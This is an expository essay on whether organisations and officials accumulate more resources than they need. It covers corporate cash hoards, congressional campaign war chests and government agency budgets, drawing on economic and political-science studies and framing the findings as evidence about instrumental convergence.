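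Holding cash for a crisis has paid off for Berkshire before. In the autumn of 2008, when few others would lend, it put $5 billion into Goldman Sachs and $3 billion into General Electric. The investments paid 10% a year and included rights to buy shares cheaply. But those dividends came to only $800 million a year. If Berkshire could earn 4% on Treasury bills and 8% elsewhere, holding $350 billion in bills would cost it $14 billion a year in forgone returns. To make the wait worthwhile, it would need far larger bargains than it found in 2008, or a steep fall in share prices.

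Jensen's argument fits Buffett badly. He drew a salary of 100,000 dollars a year and had nearly all his wealth in Berkshire shares, so he bore much more of the cost of idle cash than an ordinary chief executive would. He might have been too cautious, but he had little to gain from Berkshire's size alone.

Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith used Microsoft as an illustration because it had more excess cash, relative to its sales, than almost 95% of the companies they studied. Since 2023, Microsoft and other large technology companies have spent enormous sums on data centres for AI, which makes their old reserves look less idle.

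Less of this spending may have come out of the reserves than the fall in cash suggests. Meta, which owns Facebook, held 77.8 billion dollars at the end of 2024 and 44.5 billion nine months later. In that time its operations brought in about 80 billion dollars, and it spent about 50 billion on capital projects, mostly data centres and equipment. Meta could therefore have paid for the building out of current income. It also spent about 26 billion buying back its own shares, which accounts for most of the fall in cash.

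Meta then borrowed 30 billion dollars by selling bonds in October 2025, nearly as much as its cash had fallen. It arranged about 27 billion more for a data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. For 2026 it forecast capital spending of 115 to 135 billion dollars. Spending on that scale could exceed what the business brings in, which would make a reserve more important.

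Oracle joined the race to build data centres without a hoard of cash. It had only about 11 billion dollars of cash in May 2025, and it sold 18 billion dollars of bonds that September as it expanded. Its position is more fragile than Meta's because it depends more on lenders' patience.

Defenders of large cash holdings can argue that the cash has option value. Nobody in 2015 could have told shareholders how much computing power AI would need ten years later, but companies with strong balance sheets could commit to it early. Cash can help even if the company never spends it, because lenders offer better terms to a borrower that could repay them immediately.

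A critic can answer that managers with a lot of money will always find something to do with it. The managers of Jensen's oil companies thought they were investing when they kept drilling. Meta's division for virtual reality and related devices lost more than 60 billion dollars between 2020 and 2024, and Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes, could carry on whatever other shareholders thought. Both sides expect companies to spend the money eventually, so the spending by itself is little evidence for either.

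### Evidence that would separate option value from a search for something to buy

The returns on data centres would be more informative. A researcher could compare them across companies that had similar businesses in 2022 but different amounts of cash. If the cash had option value, the companies with more of it should have built sooner or on better terms, and earned at least as much per dollar invested as the others. If managers were only looking for a way to spend it, those companies should have built more and earned less per dollar, especially where shareholders had little control. The answer will take years, because a data centre that looks wasteful in its second year may be full in its fifth.

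Companies with a lot of cash also tend to be good at what they do, which would bias this comparison in favour of option value, so the best evidence would come from companies that got their cash by luck. In *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (1994), Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer studied eleven companies that received money from winning or settling a lawsuit, which left their business prospects unchanged. They concluded that managers used the money mainly to keep the company alive and independent with themselves in charge. Eleven companies is a very small sample, but the 2017 reform could supply a larger one because it freed cash in some companies but not others a few years before the rush to build data centres.

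It would also help to know when companies spend their cash. Cash is most valuable when outside money is scarce, as it was in 2008. A company is treating its reserve as an option if it spends the reserve when loans are hard to get and borrows when they are easy to get, but not if it spends whenever it has a surplus.

Any such study would also have to count the hoards that were never used. Suppose 100 companies each hold 10 billion dollars above their prudent reserves for 20 years, at a cost of 2 cents per dollar each year. Each gives up 4 billion dollars, for a total of 400 billion. If 50 of them meet an opportunity they could not have taken without the cash, each opportunity must be worth 8 billion for the hoarding to break even. If only five do, each must be worth 80 billion. To find out which case is closer to the truth, a researcher would have to follow every company that had a large surplus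 in, say, 2005, including those that never had an opportunity like AI.

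## What politicians do with campaign money they do not spend

Candidates for the US Congress don't have to spend everything they raise for an election. A winner keeps the balance in her campaign's account, and it becomes her war chest if she runs again. Donors have no vote on how much a campaign keeps, and nobody can buy the campaign to get its cash, so the money is hard to take from her. The law now forbids her to spend it on herself, so a desire for personal wealth can't easily explain why she keeps it.

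### How a war chest builds up

Goodliffe (2004), in *War Chests as Precautionary Savings*, studied 3,353 races for the House of Representatives between 1982 and 1998 in which the incumbent ran. In 1998 dollars, the median incumbent spent $451,000 on the campaign, and the median balance at the end of the year was $106,000, enough for less than a quarter of a typical campaign.

A few members of Congress hold far more. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, had about $19 million in his campaign account when he announced a run for the Senate in May 2025, after years of winning his House seat easily.

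A retiring member can lawfully give any amount of her leftover campaign money to a party committee or a charity, according to the FEC (the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law), and for six months she can use it to pay the costs of winding down her office. Fortune's *What happens to leftover campaign funds when a candidate drops out* (2020) lists other options, such as refunding donors, giving up to $2,000 to another candidate, or saving the money for a future run.

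She also has no deadline for emptying the account. The Congressional Research Service's *Permissible and Prohibited Uses of Campaign Funds* counts more than 40 bills since 2012 that would change the rules on campaign money. Some of them would set a time limit, but Congress has rarely changed the law.

### Whether the money scares off challengers

The usual explanation for a war chest is that it deters strong opponents, and Janet Box-Steffensmeier found in 1996 that it does. Her study, whose data she released as *Dynamic Analysis of the Role of War Chests in Campaign Strategy* (2002), covered 397 House races in 1990. It tracked each member's cash over the course of the campaign and estimated how it affected when a strong challenger entered. Goodliffe points out that this method measures delay, though a challenger who delays past the primary can no longer run.

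Jay Goodliffe reached the opposite conclusion in 2001. The Institute for Free Speech's *The Effect of War Chests on Challenger Entry in U.S. House Elections* (2001), a short summary of his article, reports that he attributed earlier findings to missing variables. He also objected to measuring cash late in the campaign. A member with no serious opponent has little to spend money on, so a large balance by the summer may be the result of weak opposition rather than its cause. Goodliffe prefers to measure what the member had left at the end of the previous election, before most challengers decide whether to run.

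Measuring war chests early doesn't solve the problem of missing variables. Suppose 100 members are popular and 100 are unpopular. Strong challengers run against 10 of the popular members and 40 of the unpopular ones, regardless of the size of the members' war chests. Donors prefer likely winners, so 80 of the popular members have large war chests but only 20 of the unpopular ones do. Of the 100 members with large war chests, 16 face a strong challenger, compared with 34 of the 100 with small ones. A researcher who ignored popularity would conclude that a large war chest cuts the risk by about half, even though war chests have no effect in this example.

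Goodliffe (2007), in *Campaign War Chests and Challenger Quality in Senate Elections*, repeated the test on 289 Senate races from 1980 to 2000. He measured cash 22 months before each election and controlled for the senator's previous vote, among other things. War chests had no detectable effect on the experience of the other party's challenger. There was some sign that they deterred challengers from the senator's own party. Increasing a fairly small war chest to a fairly large one, by about $540,000, cut the chance of a primary opponent from 51% to 45%, but this result depended on how he measured the war chest.

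Other researchers disagree about whether war chests deter challengers. *Campaign War Chests in Congressional Elections* (Ansolabehere and Snyder, 2000) found little evidence that they did in House races over two decades. *Campaign War Chests as a Barrier to Entry in Congressional Races* (Hersch and McDougall, 1994) found that a large war chest made both a contested race and a strong challenger less likely. *Campaign war chests and challenger emergence in state legislative elections* (Hogan, 2001) found that war chests deterred challengers across eight states, but less so where the legislature was more professional.

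Some individual cases also look like deterrence. Alfonse D'Amato won a New York Senate seat in 1980 with only 45% of the vote, and Elizabeth Holtzman, the Democrat he beat, planned to run against him again. D'Amato raised over $4 million before the 1986 election season, and an aide to Holtzman said that this was a large part of why she stayed out (Goodliffe 2005, *When Do War Chests Deter?*).

D'Amato was a weak incumbent with a huge war chest, as Goodliffe's 2005 model predicts. The strongest members don't need a war chest to deter good challengers. Among the members who do deter them, the weakest need the most money. A study that tests whether more money always goes with weaker challengers could therefore miss real deterrence.

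Money can also work as a signal. *Campaign Fund-raising and Spending for Deterrence and Savings* (Goodliffe, 2009) models challengers who don't know exactly how strong a member is. Suppose a state senator would give up her seat to run for Congress only if she had a better than 30% chance of winning. Her chances would be 40% against a weak member, 25% against a middling one and 10% against a strong one. If all three raise $2 million and she can't tell them apart, her expected chance is the average, 25%, so she stays out. The weak member avoids a serious challenge by raising as much as the strong one.

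Goodliffe concludes from the 2009 model that the existing tests, which must include his own, are uninformative. That seems slightly too strong, because the tests are evidence against a large, general deterrent effect, though they don't rule out deterrence by vulnerable members like D'Amato. Deterrence is a weaker explanation for the money that safe members hold, since they would rarely face a strong challenger anyway.

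### Saving for a hard race

A safe member might still save in case her seat stops being safe. In Goodliffe's 2004 model, which leaves out deterrence, a member raises money before she knows who will run against her, then decides how much to spend once she knows. If the opponent is weak, she has raised more than she needs and keeps the rest for next time. Because she can carry the surplus over, she can err on the side of raising too much.

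Saving also spreads out the work of fund-raising. In the model, each extra dollar is harder to raise than the last. Suppose that raising $x$ million dollars for one election takes $x^2$ units of effort, and that a member will need 1 million for this election and 3 million for the next. Raising each sum when she needs it takes $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$ units. If she raises 2 million each time and saves 1 million from this election for the next, it takes $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$.

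The House data fit the model's main prediction. Members whose challenger had held elected office finished with $102,000 on average, compared with $188,000 for those who faced a less experienced challenger and $250,000 for those who ran unopposed. After controlling for other differences, Goodliffe estimated that a member who would keep $106,000 after facing a weak challenger would keep about $70,000 after facing a strong one and $145,000 after running unopposed.

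However, members would have more left over after easy races even if they never thought about the next one. A better test of precaution is whether a member who wants a reserve of a certain size raises less once she has it. Goodliffe found that a member who had saved $119,000 more than another raised only about $1,000 less for the next election, a difference that was not statistically significant. It became significant when he stopped controlling for how much she had spent in the previous election, so the evidence is mixed.

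Ansolabehere and Snyder found more support for the idea that politicians stop saving at some point. In their data, House members acted as if they had a finite target for their total savings. Short-term luck, such as a scandal, a good year for the party or a weak challenger, accounted for much of the variation in savings that they could explain.

Senators' war chests look even more like leftover money. In the 2007 study, senators who faced a larger pool of potential strong challengers did not clearly build up more money in advance. A senator whose vote share was 5 points higher finished the campaign with roughly $100,000 more, while senators whose challengers spent more had less left. About half of a typical Senate war chest was cash from the previous campaign.

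Members in districts that favoured their own party may also save more, though this result was not statistically significant. Goodliffe had expected the reverse, because members in hostile districts have more to fear. He suggests that safe members receive more than they need, particularly from interest groups that want access to them. If so, part of a war chest is there because donors wanted to give, and is weak evidence of how much the member wants to hold.

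### Giving money away to gain a better post

A member with a safe seat can also use spare money to advance within Congress. In 1978 Henry Waxman, a second-term member from a safe Los Angeles district, gave $24,000 to colleagues on his committee and became chair of its health subcommittee ahead of more senior members. Rothenberg and Wu describe this in *At What Price?* as perhaps the first well-known example. At the time, most members with spare cash preferred to hoard it, even when party leaders asked them to share.

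The parties began to demand a share in the 1990s, and control of the House became much less certain after the Republicans won it in 1994. *Congressional Parties, Fundraising, and Committee Ambition* (Heberlig 2003) describes a Republican drive in 2000 to collect $16 million from the party's own members. Each received a "nonvoluntary" pledge card with an amount based on rank, and the Speaker told them their contributions would help determine their committee assignments. Heberlig found that members who gave more to the party and its candidates between 1991 and 2002 were more likely to move to a prestigious committee, and that the link was stronger when the majority was narrow.

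Heberlig and Larson conclude in *Congressional Parties, Institutional Ambition, and the Financing of Majority Control* that large donations have become mandatory for members of Congress who want to rise in either party. In *U.S. House Incumbent Fundraising and Spending* (2015), they report that as sitting members pass more money among themselves, less reaches potential new recruits.

Minkin, Beckel and Ni (2025) found in *Another Look at the Price of Power* that, for top members of four powerful House committees, about a sixth of campaign spending in 2023 and 2024 typically went to the party's House campaign committee. For Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, the share was 53%. He steered more than $2.5 million to his party in all, and then beat a rival to become chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee. Leaked Democratic documents from 2022 show a target of $1.8 million over two years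 for the chairs of the most powerful committees.

Rothenberg and Wu found that between 2003 and 2022, a tenfold increase in a member's contributions was associated with 18% higher odds of holding any valuable post in the next Congress, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%. The odds of holding a party leadership post were 251% higher, which would raise a 2% chance to about 7%, though that estimate is very imprecise. The association was clear among Republicans but mostly weak among Democrats.

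Part of this link must come from ambition and skill, since a member who is good at raising money may also be good at winning allies. The demands are also weaker than they sound, since only about a fifth of Democratic members gave at least 90% of what the party asked in the years for which its targets have leaked. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on the Democratic left, and members of the Freedom Caucus, on the Republican right, have publicly rejected the system.

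The members who do pay behave much as instrumental convergence predicts. A member who wants lower taxes and one who wants wider health coverage would both gain from a seat on the committee that writes tax law, and both can improve their chances of getting one by raising money. But they gain influence by giving that money away, so they should have less left unspent when the strategy works well.

The party also makes these demands because of an agency problem. Money in the account of a member with a safe seat could have helped a colleague in a close race, so the party wants her to keep less than she would choose to. When the party began to reward sharing, many members shared more, so they had probably hoarded partly because they had no better use for the money.

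### When members could keep the money

Until 1979, a retiring member of Congress could keep leftover campaign money for personal use. Congress then banned this but exempted members who were already in office. According to the Campaign Legal Center (2018), Congress repealed the exemption in 1989. The members it covered could still take the money, but only if they left by the end of the term that ran through 1992.

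Members had to choose between keeping the money and keeping their seats, which gave researchers a natural experiment. According to a March 2000 release from Stanford Business School, 159 members qualified in 1992, and about a sixth of Congress had more than $100,000 in such funds. Clarke, Feigert and colleagues (1999) count 66 members who retired from the House before that year's elections, the most since the Second World War, in *More Time with My Money*.

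According to Goodliffe, the political scientists Timothy Groseclose and Keith Krehbiel concluded in 1994 that the money was the main cause of these retirements. They had to separate its effect from that of a scandal over members who had overdrawn their House bank accounts, which gave some of them another reason to retire.

Jeffrey Milyo emphasised how little the money seemed to matter. The full title of *The Economics of Political Campaign Finance* (Milyo 1997) includes the phrase "Puzzle of the Not Very Greedy Grandfathers", where the grandfathers are the members whom the exemption covered. Sixty-six members retired, and even if all of them had qualified for the exemption, another 93 who qualified did not retire. But Milyo also found that members willingly gave up some electoral security for financial gain between 1986 and 1990.

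These findings are compatible if members differed in how much another term was worth to them. Groseclose and Milyo estimated from the 1992 decisions that it would have taken about $3 million to persuade a member with the median net worth of $356,000 to leave. That member would not retire for a $400,000 war chest. But a member who expected to leave in two years anyway might value the extra term at only $300,000, and would then retire for the $400,000. The money could therefore explain many of the retirements even though most eligible members turned it down.

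Turning the money down shows that these members valued the office more, as one would expect of people who had spent years trying to keep it, though they may still have wanted the money.

Private use seems to have been a minor reason for building a war chest. In Goodliffe's 2004 study, members who could keep their leftover funds saved about $12,000 more than similar members who could not, a difference that might easily be due to chance. The true effect may be larger, because his sample includes only members running again and leaves out the final balances of those who retired with the money. But members elected after the exemption closed also built war chests, though they could never keep the money.

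### How much a larger fund could buy

The economist Gordon Tullock asked in the early 1970s why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government policy is worth to the people it affects. Spending on the 2000 federal elections came to about $3 billion, while the federal government spent about $1.8 trillion that year. If contributions reliably bought favourable policies, companies should have been willing to pay far more.

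Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argue in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2002, published as an article in 2003) that contributions are mostly a form of political participation rather than a way of buying policy. Most of the money comes from individuals, who give much as they might to any other cause they care about. This fits badly with Goodliffe's suggestion that interest groups seeking access fill the accounts of safe members. Under either explanation, though, donors may keep giving to a popular member long after she has enough.

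Goodliffe's models assume that each extra dollar of campaign spending adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. If money has limited power over votes and policy, the instrumental reading does not predict enormous funds, because a member with sensible plans has little reason to accumulate one. This is consistent with the median House member, who did not accumulate an enormous fund.

### Which part of a war chest is excess

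A member gives up unusually little by keeping an extra dollar of campaign money. She can't spend it on herself, so she loses only what it could do for her party, her allies or a charity. If those matter little to her, it is prudent to keep nearly everything she might need in the hardest race she could plausibly face. By that standard, the typical House balance of the 1980s and 1990s contained little or no excess.

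It is harder to tell whether a large balance in a safe seat is excessive. Suppose a House member holds $5 million. The hardest race she could face would cost $4 million, and she could raise $1.5 million of that after a strong challenger appeared, so her prudent reserve is at most $2.5 million. If she has also promised $1 million to her party, the remaining $1.5 million is excess. But if she is planning to run for the Senate, as Krishnamoorthi did, she may have no excess at all. Outsiders often can't know her plan until she announces it.

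Even when a politician clearly has more campaign money than she needs, this is weak evidence that she wants more, because she gives up little by keeping it. Her fundraising is better evidence, because calling donors takes time she could spend on something else. If she has $5 million, a safe seat, no plans for higher office and no party target to meet, and still spends her afternoons asking for more, habit or a liking for money becomes a more plausible explanation.

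A member of Congress who retires and doesn't intend to run again no longer needs a reserve for elections, so almost all her campaign money beyond the cost of closing her office is excess unless she has decided where to give it. Some former members do run again, such as Evan Bayh, who left the Senate in 2011 and still had more than $9 million in his campaign account when he ran and lost in 2016. Mark Takai, a congressman from Hawaii, died in July 2016, but his campaign kept paying a consultant for more than a year.

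## Whether government agencies seek larger budgets than their work needs

Most American agencies must commit most of the money Congress gives them for the year by 30 September or lose it, so their officials have little chance to hoard cash. They can still seek a larger yearly budget and the staff it pays for, and the best-known economic theory of government agencies assumes that they do.

### Niskanen's model

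William Niskanen, a former analyst in the US Department of Defense, gave an early version of his theory of bureaucracy in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and expanded it into a book in 1971. He lists things the head of an agency might want, including a higher salary, perquisites, reputation, power, an agency that is easy to run, and the chance to change things, and contends that all of these increase with the agency's total budget. Even an official who cares little about money and a great deal about the public interest would therefore try to make the budget larger.

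Niskanen's claim that officials seek larger budgets is very nearly a claim of instrumental convergence within government. If he is right, agency budgets are fairly good evidence for Goal Pursuit, with the officials as the agents.

Niskanen assumes that only the agency knows what its work costs, and that it offers the legislature a fixed amount of output for a fixed total budget, which the legislature can only accept or refuse. A café that charges 3 dollars a cup lets customers decide how many cups to buy, so they gain on every cup they value at more than 3 dollars. An agency that offers 40 miles of road or none can instead charge the full amount the roads are worth to the legislature.

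Suppose a highways agency builds $Q$ miles of road, which are worth $100Q - Q^2$ million dollars to the public and cost at least $20Q + Q^2$ million to build. Each mile is worth less than the one before, because the agency builds the most useful roads first, and costs more, because it runs out of easy land. The public's surplus is the value minus the cost:

$$(100Q - Q^2) - (20Q + Q^2) = 80Q - 2Q^2$$

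An extra mile adds $80 - 4Q$ million dollars to the surplus. This addition falls to zero at 20 miles, so 20 is the efficient number. Those 20 miles are worth 1,600 million dollars and cost 800 million, leaving a surplus of 800 million.

The head of the agency wants the largest budget, not the largest surplus. The legislature will pay up to $100Q - Q^2$, which keeps rising until $Q$ reaches 50. But 50 miles would be worth 2,500 million and cost 3,500 million, so the agency could not deliver them. The most it can promise is the number of miles whose value just covers their cost:

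$$80Q - 2Q^2 = 0$$

which gives $Q = 40$. The agency receives 2,400 million dollars and spends all of it on roads. The surplus is zero, so the public is no better off than if it had no new roads at all.

This agency builds every mile as cheaply as possible, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with it. But it wastes money by building too many miles. The fortieth costs about 100 million dollars and is worth about 20 million.

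If building costs fell by half, the head would stop at 50 miles, because the legislature would pay less for a longer network. The roads would then cost 1,750 million and the budget would be 2,500 million. Niskanen calls the extra 750 million "fat". He expects such an agency to watch its costs only to make sure they use up the budget.

### How much depends on the legislature

Miller and Moe (1983) object in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* that Niskanen's legislature behaves irrationally, because it tells the agency the most it would pay for each level of output and then lets the agency choose the level. They keep his assumption that officials maximise their budgets, but assume that a legislative committee makes the final decision and pays a flat price per unit of output.

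Suppose the committee tells the highways agency how many miles it would buy at each price. At $p$ million dollars a mile it would buy $(100 - p)/2$ miles, so the budget would be $p(100 - p)/2$ million dollars. The agency gets the largest budget by quoting 50 million dollars a mile, at which the committee buys 25 miles.

Now suppose the committee makes the agency say how many miles it would build at each price, but doesn't reveal which price it will pick. The agency head's best answer for each price is then the largest number of miles that price would cover. The committee learns the agency's true average cost from her answers and uses it to buy 20 miles at 40 million dollars each.

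| How they bargain | Miles built | Budget (millions) | Cost (millions) | Public's gain (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| The committee says first what it would buy | 25 | 1,250 | 1,125 | 625 |
| The agency says first what it would supply | 20 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

The official wants the largest possible budget in all three rows, yet the number of miles she gets ranges from the efficient number to twice that. The size of an agency is therefore poor evidence of what its officials want, since a lean agency may have a shrewd committee.

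Niskanen partly defended his model by arguing that the committees overseeing agencies attract legislators who want unusually large amounts of the agency's service, and that such a committee can present the full legislature with a budget to accept or reject. Miller and Moe reply that appropriations committees had a reputation for frugality, and that if committees do inflate budgets, the legislature deserves much of the blame. They think Niskanen's model probably fits best where a school board puts a tax proposal to local voters, who can only vote yes or no.

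### Spare money and interesting work

Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that officials want the spare part of the budget, a form of slack equal to what the agency receives minus what its work has to cost. If the head of the highways agency could still make a take-it-or-leave-it offer but cared only about slack, she would maximise $80Q - 2Q^2$, which is the public's surplus. She would build the efficient 20 miles, charge 1,600 million dollars for them, which is twice the necessary price, and keep 800 million to use as she liked.

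*The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer 2013), an obituary of Niskanen, recounts how this criticism led him to revise his model in 1975. In the new version, officials care about both output and the spare money, which Niskanen called the discretionary budget. Civil service rules stop them from taking it as pay, so they take it as other benefits, such as not having to press their staff to work hard. They also have a reason to hide it, because a legislature that discovered the true cost of the output might cut the next budget. This makes the revised theory harder to test, since the officials with the most spare money should also be the best at concealing it.

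The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy made a more basic objection in 1991, arguing that senior officials would rather do interesting, high-status work close to ministers than manage a large organisation. He also distinguished the money an agency spends on its own staff and offices from the money it passes on to contractors, benefit claimants or other public bodies, and argued that senior officials gain little when the amount passed on grows.

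Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, likewise objects that an official with a large budget may control little of it. The US Social Security Administration, for instance, pays out well over a trillion dollars a year, but Congress sets the formula for each pension. Running the agency costs around 1% of that sum, and its head has far more say over that spending than over the pensions.

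If Dunleavy is right, officials may want to give work away. From 1988 the British government moved much of the civil service's routine work, such as paying benefits and issuing passports, into separate agencies, and kept small policy departments close to ministers. If officials had wanted large departments, they would probably have resisted this more than they did. But Margaret Thatcher's government chose the reform, so it may be better evidence of what ministers wanted than of what officials wanted.

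The officials in Dunleavy's model still pursue means that would serve many goals, including influence and access to ministers, but they don't need a large budget to get them. The instrumental convergence thesis doesn't predict which of two useful things an official will choose.

### Parkinson's Admiralty

In a humorous 1955 article in *The Economist*, the naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson proposed the law that work expands to fill the time available for it. He argued that offices grow because officials want more subordinates but not more rivals, and because they make work for each other. His example was the Admiralty, the department that ran Britain's navy, and his figures for it are the most famous on this subject.

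| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

The British navy had one Admiralty official for every 73 sailors in 1914 and one for every 28 in 1928. Parkinson concluded that the number of officials would have grown at about the same rate if there had been no sailors.

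Parkinson's table leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge whether the Admiralty's growth was self-serving. It counts battleships and similar vessels, which Britain had agreed to limit in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but not submarines, aircraft carriers or destroyers. It also doesn't show how much work the officials had, and the First World War had left them with new technology to manage and many more pensions to administer. The Admiralty may have had too few staff in 1914, since it had set up a proper naval war staff only two years earlier. Parkinson also picked one department and two years, presumably because they supported his point. Self-serving growth could have produced his figures, but so could an increase in the navy's administrative work.

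### What officials gain and what they say they want

Better tests began to appear in the 1970s. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects research from the first two decades after Niskanen's book. Weimer describes the overall record as mixed.

Agencies like Niskanen's highways agency should spend more in total when their work gets cheaper. If each mile of road cost 10 million dollars less to build, that agency would build 45 miles instead of 40, and its budget would rise from 2,400 million dollars to 2,475 million. McGuire's *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) compared this prediction, and a related one about how many workers agencies hire, with existing research on government spending, which supported neither.

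That is evidence against the whole model, including the take-it-or-leave-it offer, so we can't tell from it which part is wrong. Other researchers have studied the officials' motives directly.

If officials want their agencies to grow because growth raises their pay, pay should rise faster in growing agencies. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, tested this for white-collar American federal employees and found no significant positive relationship overall. They give more detail in a later book chapter, *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994). Their sample covered 15,000 employees of 45 agencies in 1980 and 1985. Only one of their many tests found a clear effect, and in that test doubling an agency's size would have raised salaries by only 4.4% compared with an agency that didn't grow. This effect lost its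 statistical significance when they left out the Department of Defense.

The reason is that most of these employees were on a single national pay scale, and promotion depended heavily on seniority. Johnson and Libecap also found no sign that pay rises were larger in years when the federal workforce as a whole grew faster. Between 1949 and 1990, state and local government employment grew by 292% and federal civilian employment by only 63%, yet federal workers kept a pay advantage of roughly 20% to 40% throughout.

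This removes one of the reasons the officials in Niskanen's model have for seeking growth, but not the others. A larger agency might still bring its head more power or a better reputation, and the sample consisted mostly of ordinary employees, who don't set budgets. Jensen argued that managers expand companies partly because bigger companies pay them more. If bigger agencies don't pay more, and agencies still seek growth just as eagerly as companies do, then pay is not the main reason.

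For *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat?*, Dolan (2002) surveyed members of the Senior Executive Service, the highest level of the federal career staff, in 1996 and 1997 and compared their views on spending with the public's. Government Executive (2002), a magazine for federal managers, reports that 47% of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10% of the executives. The executives were keener than the public to spend more on only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. Executives at the health department wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their own department handled.

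Dolan acknowledges that the executives knew more about existing spending, and that people often ask for more of everything when a pollster doesn't mention taxes. An executive could therefore want less spending than the public does and still want more than the work needs. She might also tell a researcher that health spending is high enough and still ask for more staff. But if working in an agency made people want it to grow, executives should at least have favoured their own programmes over other departments', and Dolan found little sign of this.

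The votes of public employees lead to a similar conclusion. Johnson and Libecap cite a survey of Michigan voters in which state employees, like the general electorate, preferred to reduce state spending. They also cite research by Blais and Dion with Donald Blake, who found that American public employees leaned only modestly towards the Democrats, which the researchers took to be the party favouring bigger government.

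### The September rush

Officials' behaviour at the end of the financial year looks much more like greed. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal agencies spend 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week before it. Their 2013 working paper covers 14.6 million purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week accounted for 8.7% of this spending, compared with 1.9% if it had been spread evenly. Spending on building repairs, office furniture and computing rose especially sharply.

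Project quality also fell at the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney examined 686 large computing projects, worth $130 billion, which the government had rated on cost, timeliness and the judgment of each agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a below-average score.

Sensible officials could produce this pattern without wanting a bigger agency. Suppose a parks agency holds back 10 million dollars in case storms damage its buildings, and no storm comes. In late September, it can either return the money or spend it all on new furniture that adds only 3 million dollars of value to its work. Its head will buy the furniture if she cares at all about that work, although taxpayers lose 7 million dollars in value. Holding the money until September was prudent, and the waste comes from the deadline for spending it.

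Agencies may also rush to spend because they want larger budgets, and Congress could take unspent money as a sign that they need less. The size of the rush can't distinguish this motive from the simpler one, because both lead an agency to spend everything.

The Department of Justice has special permission to carry unspent computing money into the next year, and Liebman and Mahoney found no September spike in its computing purchases and no fall in their quality. If its officials had simply liked spending, or had feared that leftover money would reduce next year's budget, the permission should have made little difference. The evidence on quality comes from one department and a small number of contracts, so it isn't conclusive. Still, officials seem to have responded to the incentives created by the rule.

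Letting agencies carry over unspent money works only if Congress doesn't offset the savings by cutting their next budgets. If it cut a dollar for every dollar carried over, officials would go back to spending everything they had left in September. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that if Congress firmly promised not to do this, an agency could get the same value from 87 cents that it now gets from a dollar. Even extending the spending deadline by three months would bring almost three-quarters of the gain, because agencies could avoid their worst purchases.

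Nobody has tested what agencies would do if they could save money for decades, as companies can. They might build up cash reserves much like those companies hold.

### How often agencies close

Officials who were good at protecting their resources should at least be able to keep their agencies open, and many writers have assumed that agencies almost never close. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman seemed to confirm this in 1976, when he reported that only 27 of 421 agencies had closed. But his figures suffer from survivorship bias, because he compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 and so missed any that opened and closed in between.

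Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, corrected this by tracing every agency he could find that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. Of 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had closed by the end of the period. Lewis gives 62%, which doesn't match his count. Including the purely advisory bodies he left out would probably have raised the share further.

However, Lewis counts an agency as closed if its name, location and functions all changed, even if many of its staff kept working elsewhere in government. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board in the Department of Transportation to do the remaining work. That year Congress also closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of the bureau's work. The 59% includes both kinds of case, so it overstates how often the money and staff disappear.

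Politics had a large effect on which agencies closed. An agency's yearly risk of closing was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to close as those set up by a president or department. Some closures look like punishment. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which the Eisenhower administration abolished, had annoyed members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and angered Southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community.

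### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration provided a much larger test in 2025, when it froze most hiring, dismissed many recent recruits, and offered to keep paying employees for several months if they agreed to resign. Roughly 150,000 accepted the offer. By early 2026, federal civilian employment was about 11% below its October 2024 level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

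Some agencies lost far more than that. The US Agency for International Development, which had around 10,000 staff, stopped running aid programmes in July 2025, and the State Department took over what was left. Only Congress can abolish the Department of Education, but in March 2025 the administration announced that it would cut the department's staff by nearly half. The Supreme Court let the dismissals go ahead that July while a legal challenge continued.

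The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, lost about a quarter of its staff in the first months of 2025, even though tax enforcement usually brings in more than it costs. By contrast, Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) about 75 billion dollars in July 2025, and by January 2026 the government said that the number of ICE officers and agents had more than doubled, from 10,000 to 22,000.

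There is no obvious reason to think IRS officials wanted to keep their agency's staff any less than ICE officials did. The president and Congress wanted different things from the two agencies and largely got them. So at least when politicians care strongly about an agency, they mostly determine its size. In years when they pay less attention, officials may have more influence.

The aid agency also fits Lewis's findings. It dates from 1961, when Democrats held the presidency and Congress, and it closed when Republicans held both. But it had survived earlier periods of full Republican control, so a change of party raises the risk of closure but doesn't guarantee it.

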